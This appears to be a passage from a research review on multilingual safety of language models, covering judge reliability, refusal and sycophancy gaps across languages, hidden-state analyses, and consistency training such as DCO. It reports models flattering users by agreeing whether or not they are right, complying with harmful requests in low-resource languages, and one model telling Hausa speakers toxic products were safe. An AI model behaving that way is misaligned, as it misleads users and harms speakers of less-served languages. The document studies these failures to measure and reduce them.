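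An error of 19% is larger than the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. The judge's errors also tend to be too lenient. Most often, it accepted a reply that gave harmful help after opening with a warning, because of that warning. If all the Japanese disagreements were of this kind, relying on the judge alone would have overstated acceptability in Japanese by 19 points. A study that relies on such a judge could easily miss a real gap between Japanese and English.

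In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. Farsi replies often explain first and decline later, or only offer a legal alternative, because a blunt refusal can seem rude. Counting refusals with this judge would therefore underestimate how often the models refuse in Farsi.

One remedy is to translate replies into English before grading them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bell and colleagues (2025) found this detects toxic text better than multilingual classifiers do in most low-resource languages. But the same review cites Shukla and colleagues (2026), who found that some harms changed meaning in translation, so safety systems missed them. Checking the judge's verdicts against those of native speakers in each language is safer, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for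 Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends doing this before relying on the judge.

Human grading is also imperfect. The Cantonese grader had to accept a reply that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed it with a disclaimer. The grader thought this rule was questionable, and it is hard to reconcile with the many cases where other graders decided that a warning was not enough.

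### Larger gaps in low-resource languages

Other researchers report worse results than the joint test did. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety training protects speakers of low-resource languages much less well. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4 often failed to refuse harmful requests in such languages. The review also cites Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people.

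The largest recent experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities, and two fixed replies to each prompt, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses. They then translated everything, and two fluent volunteers per language checked the translations.

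The models did not write anything. For each reply, the team calculated how probable the model found it, averaged over its N word pieces:

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(word piece | prompt and preceding pieces)

If the agreeing reply scored higher, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt. This method avoids grading garbled text. The table shows how often the model counted as sycophantic in 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages such as Tamil and Urdu, and five languages that developers hardly use in post-training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

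| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Hardly any training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

Mistral 7B became almost twice as sycophantic in low-resource languages, while Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, showed practically no difference. Shah and colleagues attribute these two models' consistency to training data for those languages and a vocabulary that splits Indian scripts into fewer pieces. The two factors usually come together, so this comparison can't show which matters more. The gap is not inevitable, but Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M both did much worse in the last group of languages, which their developers had not targeted.

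Shah and colleagues describe that jump as a collapse of safety, but guessing could explain much of it. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply of the two about half the time, if nothing else influenced the choice. Four of the six models scored between 45% and 57% in the last group, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Guessing would also explain why the gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones (20 points against 18 for Qwen), because a model can't treat a dangerous topic differently if it hasn't recognised it. Guessing doesn't as easily explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, though some quirk in the wording of the fixed replies might.

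Developers should care which explanation is right, because a model that can't read Khmer needs more Khmer text before more safety training will do much good.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises only because some researchers report ratios and others report differences. If 5% of a model's replies are harmful in English and 15% in Lao, one researcher can report that Lao speakers are three times as likely to get a harmful reply, and another that Lao is within 10 points of English. Deng and colleagues (2024), whose work the review covers, reported a threefold ratio between low- and high-resource languages, while the joint test reported a difference.

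The choice of languages also matters. The joint test included Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, but no language with as little text as Khmer or Lao, where Shah and colleagues found some of their worst results. "Low-resource" is also a loose term, which they apply even to Hindi. Models can also do badly in languages with plenty of text. NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) audited ten leading chatbots in seven languages and found that they repeated false claims most often in Russian and Chinese. NewsGuard attributes this to state propaganda, which is a problem with the content of the text rather than the amount.

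Attacks produce larger gaps than ordinary questions. In French, a high-resource language, both models in the joint test resisted over 90% of one type of jailbreak but only about 20% of another. Lemofouet and colleagues searched for studies of jailbreaks and adversarial attacks, among other things, so many of their sources describe what a determined attacker can achieve. Someone asking an ordinary question in Swahili faces a smaller risk, though the first Singapore contest shows it isn't zero.

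None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4 is more than three years old, the joint test used models from 2024, and the sycophancy study used small ones. In the Swiss referendum study, GPT-5.4 voted almost identically in four languages, which suggests that the best models have become more consistent across languages, but voting on a referendum is a different task from refusing a dangerous request.

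The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, still described multilingual safety testing as limited in July 2026. Tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English. The Forum also considers it unclear whether failures in other languages come from the models or from the filters companies put around them. Results for an open model without such filters may therefore not apply to a commercial chatbot, and the Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. It also wants developers to report results by language and type of harm, along with how often graders disagreed, instead of one overall score. An overall score for the joint test would have hidden both the 31-point difference between the models in Swahili and the lower privacy scores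 in English.

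## Experiments that look inside the model or retrain it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, about thirty in many small models, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers read these numbers to find where the answers in two languages start to differ. They also change the numbers, or retrain the model, to make the answers agree.

### Where factual answers diverge

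The 2023 study that introduced RankC suggested that facts pass between languages through shared word pieces. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) searched the hidden states of two small open models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, for the cause of the inconsistency. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into a ranking of words, as if that layer were the model's last.

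In the middle layers, a question and its translation produced very similar hidden states, even in languages as different as English and Arabic. The right answer also rose in the ranking there, in LLaMA2 usually as an English word. In the last few layers, a word in the language of the question replaced the English word, and errors often appeared at this point. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

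Wang and her co-authors show this with averages and examples but don't count how many errors arise this way. They also picked errors on questions that the models got right in English, so finding the English answer inside the models is not very surprising. Their repair gives a rough idea of the share. They replaced the last layers with a linear formula fitted to cases where the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, so the repair removed about 15% of each model's errors. A better repair might remove more, but this one only shows that the late step causes some of the errors.

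The late step could explain why shared word pieces matter. "Ottawa" has the same spelling in Spanish, so the model has nothing to convert, while Chinese needs a different word. But the late step can't explain the result of the 2023 editing test. The company names in that test had the same word pieces in every language, yet the false claim about Steve Jobs hardly carried over to Greek, so something must also go wrong earlier.

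Bandarkar and colleagues found signs of this in two larger models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain 128 small blocks ("experts") and use only eight of them for each word piece. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly than in those where it failed. They then switched off these experts, about 20 of some 6,000, and asked the question again. GLM lost 48.0% of its previously correct answers and Qwen lost 35.5%. When the researchers switched off the same number of random experts instead, the losses were 5.0% and 4.4%. When they switched off the experts identified for a different question, the loss was about 7%.

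The search left out the first and last layers, so these differences between languages arose in the middle of the model, before the final choice of a word. The experts may carry out some step needed to retrieve the fact rather than store it. When the researchers boosted them in every language, the models did not improve. The questions were also obscure, whereas Wang's team asked about things like capitals. Perhaps models usually retrieve a familiar fact in any language and sometimes make mistakes when they put it into words, but often fail to retrieve an obscure one.

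If a model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it in the language of the question, reasoning in another language should help. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models to work out where a fact came from, choose a language to think in, and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy by 16 points on a test of general facts. Reasoning in the original language raised it by only 7 points, so more than half of the gain came from changing language.

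### Why refusals fail in low-resource languages

When a model helps with a harmful request in Swahili, its reply alone can't show whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't refuse.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers took the average hidden state for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gave them a direction along which they could score any request for harmfulness.

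The score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst results were far above chance. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, often too low to lead to a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 10% of harmful requests in Amharic. When the researchers strengthened the signal for requests that looked harmful, and adjusted the cut-off using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, refusals of harmful requests rose to 67%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 10% to 13%.

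*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a much weaker signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its measure also starts from the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for safe ones. Call this difference *e* in English and *s* in Swahili. The share of the English signal that Swahili keeps is

share = (e · s) / (e · e) × 100%

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The main results cover three models in four languages. In eleven of the twelve combinations the share was between −8% and 9%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

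Both studies find that the refusal signal is weaker in low-resource languages, and both conclude that models can represent a harmful idea without connecting it to a refusal. A small share is also compatible with good separation, because a weak signal can still distinguish two groups if there is little noise. A negative share is harder to reconcile with good separation, since it means harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average. Qwen2.5 had a slightly negative share in Amharic, yet Aziz and his co-authors separated harmful from harmless Amharic requests in the same model, at almost the same layer. The studies used different prompts, and one derived the signal from ten languages while the other used English alone. Either difference may explain the discrepancy. For Qwen, the ten-language signal also had more influence on refusals than the English one.

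Models seem to understand at least something of the six low-resource languages that Aziz's team tested. This counts against the extreme form of the rival view, which is that models simply understand these languages poorly. The six include Khmer and Burmese, where guessing seemed a plausible explanation for the high sycophancy rates. A model that understood nothing could not sort harmful requests from harmless ones so well, unless it was reacting to superficial differences in wording. Such differences are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the sorting also worked on two other sets of safety prompts, though less well for Llama than for Gemma.

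Partial understanding probably still contributes, along with a poor link to refusal, in proportions that vary by model and language. One would expect a lower harmfulness score from a model that half understands a request. Native speakers who read the replies in the African study found weak comprehension in most of the languages, along with repetition and unintended switches of language. However, that study reports only correlations, and the models split Amharic into so many fragments that the measurements may be off.

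### How direct consistency optimization works

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) is a post-training method that pulls a model's preferences among answers in two languages towards each other. As *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* describes it, the method needs parallel prompts but no answer key. For English and Swahili it works like this:

1. A frozen copy of the model gives a probability to each candidate answer in both languages.
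2. The Swahili answers are matched with their English translations, so that both lists cover the same answers.
3. Each English probability is multiplied by the matching Swahili probability, raised to a power called the strength.
4. The products are rescaled to add up to 1. This is the target for English, and the same steps in reverse give the target for Swahili.
5. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards the two targets.

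In symbols, with β for the strength:

new(answer) = old(answer) × translated(answer)^β / total

Suppose there are two candidates, and the model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Swahili. With both strengths at 1, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B. Rescaling gives A

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

in both languages. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether A is true. If A is a common English misconception, Swahili speakers will now get it too.

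Accuracy nevertheless tends to rise, because models are usually less confident when they are wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in English. In Swahili it is close to guessing, with 0.3 for a wrong option, 0.25 for the right one and 0.225 for each of the others. Multiplying and rescaling gives the right option 0.9 in both languages, because the Swahili probabilities are too evenly spread to change the result much. On the MMMLU exam, Qwen2.5-14B's probabilities were more spread out on questions it got wrong (an entropy of 0.98) than on those it got right (0.41). If it were trained to match the DCO targets perfectly, it would score 77.0%, compared with the original model's 72.5% in English and 58.1% on average in other languages.

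The strengths determine which language moves. With a strength of 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, English would stay at about 0.90 in the two-answer example and Swahili would rise to nearly 1. This matters when one language is much weaker. In a real test with English and Swahili, equal strengths lowered English accuracy by 4.8 points and raised Swahili accuracy by 2.3. Letting mainly Swahili move raised its accuracy by 4.2 points without lowering English accuracy. Letting mainly English move lowered English accuracy by 11.7 points but gave the highest RankC of the three settings, so a developer who looked only at consistency would have chosen the worst one.

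### Comparing the methods

In September 2026, Qi and colleagues compared DCO with three other methods on the same three small models. One trains the model to prefer its English answer whenever two languages disagree. Another trains it to prefer the answer that most languages give. The third, INCLINE, shifts the hidden states of other languages towards English while the model runs, without retraining it. The table shows the range of changes in RankC across the three models, in points.

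| Method | BMLAMA | MMMLU | XCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training on English and one other language* | | | |
| INCLINE | −15.7 to −0.7 | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 |
| Prefer the English answer | +1.3 to +17.7 | −7.9 to +5.3 | −7.2 to +0.8 |
| DCO | +11.2 to +15.8 | +7.3 to +12.1 | +6.2 to +10.2 |
| *Training on all languages together* | | | |
| Prefer the majority answer | +0.2 to +2.3 | +1.1 to +2.4 | +0.1 to +0.6 |
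| Prefer the English answer | +2.1 to +21.0 | +0.2 to +5.3 | −1.4 to +0.9 |
| DCO | +12.9 to +20.4 | +8.9 to +11.6 | +7.5 to +15.8 |

DCO raised RankC in every setting, most for Gemma3 on BMLAMA (20.4 points). Preferring the English answer worked well when the answers were names but often failed when they were only letters, as with Qwen2.5 on MMMLU, where RankC fell by 7.9 points and accuracy by 11.3. Preferring the majority answer had little effect, probably because the majority was right only about half the time.

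The comparison may favour DCO somewhat. Three of the paper's five authors helped develop DCO, and RankC measures agreement over the whole ranking, which is what DCO trains. INCLINE did better in its developers' tests, and its results depend on how it is set up. But DCO also raised accuracy in 17 of 18 settings, which the choice of consistency score can't explain.

DCO's gains did not transfer well when the answer format changed. Training with DCO on BMLAMA, where answers are words, hardly changed RankC on MMMLU, where they are letters. Training on XCSQA, which also uses letters, raised RankC on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points. In an earlier test of DCO, training on 390 high-school microeconomics questions raised consistency by 11 points on anatomy questions from the same exam. The microeconomics questions have nothing to do with anatomy, so the model may have learned to treat the letters A to D alike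 in every language.

When Qi's team fitted INCLINE on BMLAMA and tested it on MMMLU, Aya's RankC rose by 26.5 points while its accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. The rise in RankC was misleading because the model had begun to choose nearly the same letter every time.

Changing hidden states can work, as Wang's linear formula did, but it is delicate. In July 2026, Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He wanted to change which of several acceptable answers the model preferred, not to make it more truthful. He calculated a "steering vector" from pairs of answers, one favoured in English and one in the other language, and added it to the hidden state at a chosen layer. In eight of nine tests, the English answers moved closer to those in the other language.

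But steering also changed answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one setting, the Spanish vector made answers worse for 234 subjects and better for 58. Instructing the model to answer from the perspective of someone from the other culture worked best overall. On cultural questions, this raised the share of local choices from 33% to 86%, while steering left it at 33%. Manev concludes that inconsistency is partly a "selection problem", since the model already has the other culture's answer but gives the English-speaking world's answer when prompted in English. This explanation fits questions like his better than factual errors such as a wrong founding year.

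### Consistency beyond accuracy

A method that makes a model more accurate will usually make it more consistent as well. In June 2026, Diskind and colleagues devised a test of whether a method adds anything further. They sort pairs of answers in two languages into three groups, according to whether both are right, one is right or both are wrong. They then calculate the agreement to expect if the new method changes only the sizes of the groups:

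expected agreement = Σ (new share of pairs in group) × (old agreement rate in group)

In a hypothetical case, pairs always agree when both answers are right, never when only one is, and 30% of the time when both are wrong. Under a new method, both answers are right in 60% of pairs, only one is right in 20%, and both are wrong in 20%. The expected agreement is 60% + 0% + 6% = 66%. If the observed agreement is 72%, the method has added 6 percentage points of agreement beyond what accuracy explains.

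The researchers also found a six-point difference when models answered each question through several languages and combined the results. That experiment tested prompting, so the figure is not direct evidence about DCO.

The extra consistency is less clearly a benefit. In the made-up case, all of it comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong, whose agreement rises from 30% to 60%. Real data are messier because the language model that graded the answers makes mistakes, but most of the extra agreement must still come from the same error appearing in more languages. That makes a model more predictable, but someone who checks an answer by asking again in a second language is less likely to notice the mistake.

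### The risk to proper differences

DCO treats every difference between languages as something to reduce. If its training data included the question about tipping, it would make the English and Japanese answers more alike, even though both are right. Its developers warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

Qi and colleagues looked for such damage after training on questions whose answers don't depend on culture. They first used multiple-choice questions whose right answers in English differ from those in Chinese or Persian. DCO changed Qwen2.5's accuracy on these by between −0.2 and +1.7 points. This is reassuring, but the test was small, with 100 questions for Chinese and 60 for Persian. The model also got only 16% of the Persian questions right before the training, so its accuracy there had little room to fall.

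When the models answered questions about everyday life in their own words, their accuracy outside English fell in six of nine settings. Most drops were about half a point or less, but Gemma3 lost 2.2 points in one setting and 4.3 in another.

The researchers suggest that the damage was limited because the model represents culture-dependent questions differently from other questions. A simple classifier could tell the two apart by their hidden states, but it could also do so from the words alone, so the difference may not reflect any notion of culture in the model. The result applies to training data without culture-dependent questions, so a developer who used DCO on ordinary user questions would have to filter those out first.

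In a May 2026 study, Resck and colleagues addressed cultural questions whose answers should match across languages because the user has stated a nationality. They asked a model everyday questions that mentioned no country, in eight languages, and identified the answer it chose in the most languages. If the model chose that answer in at least two languages and there was no tie, they trained it to prefer that answer in all eight. The training data contained no stated nationalities.

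The effect carried over to users who did state one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the average for these users rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.42 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.62 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B.

A model that gave a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language would score perfectly on agreement while ignoring the user's identity. The team therefore measured respect for users' stated identities separately, and reports that the training largely preserved it. Where it did not, a softer version of the majority rule recovered most of the loss. After training, Qwen and Llama agreed most across languages when the user was American, perhaps because the answers that most languages share are often American to begin with.
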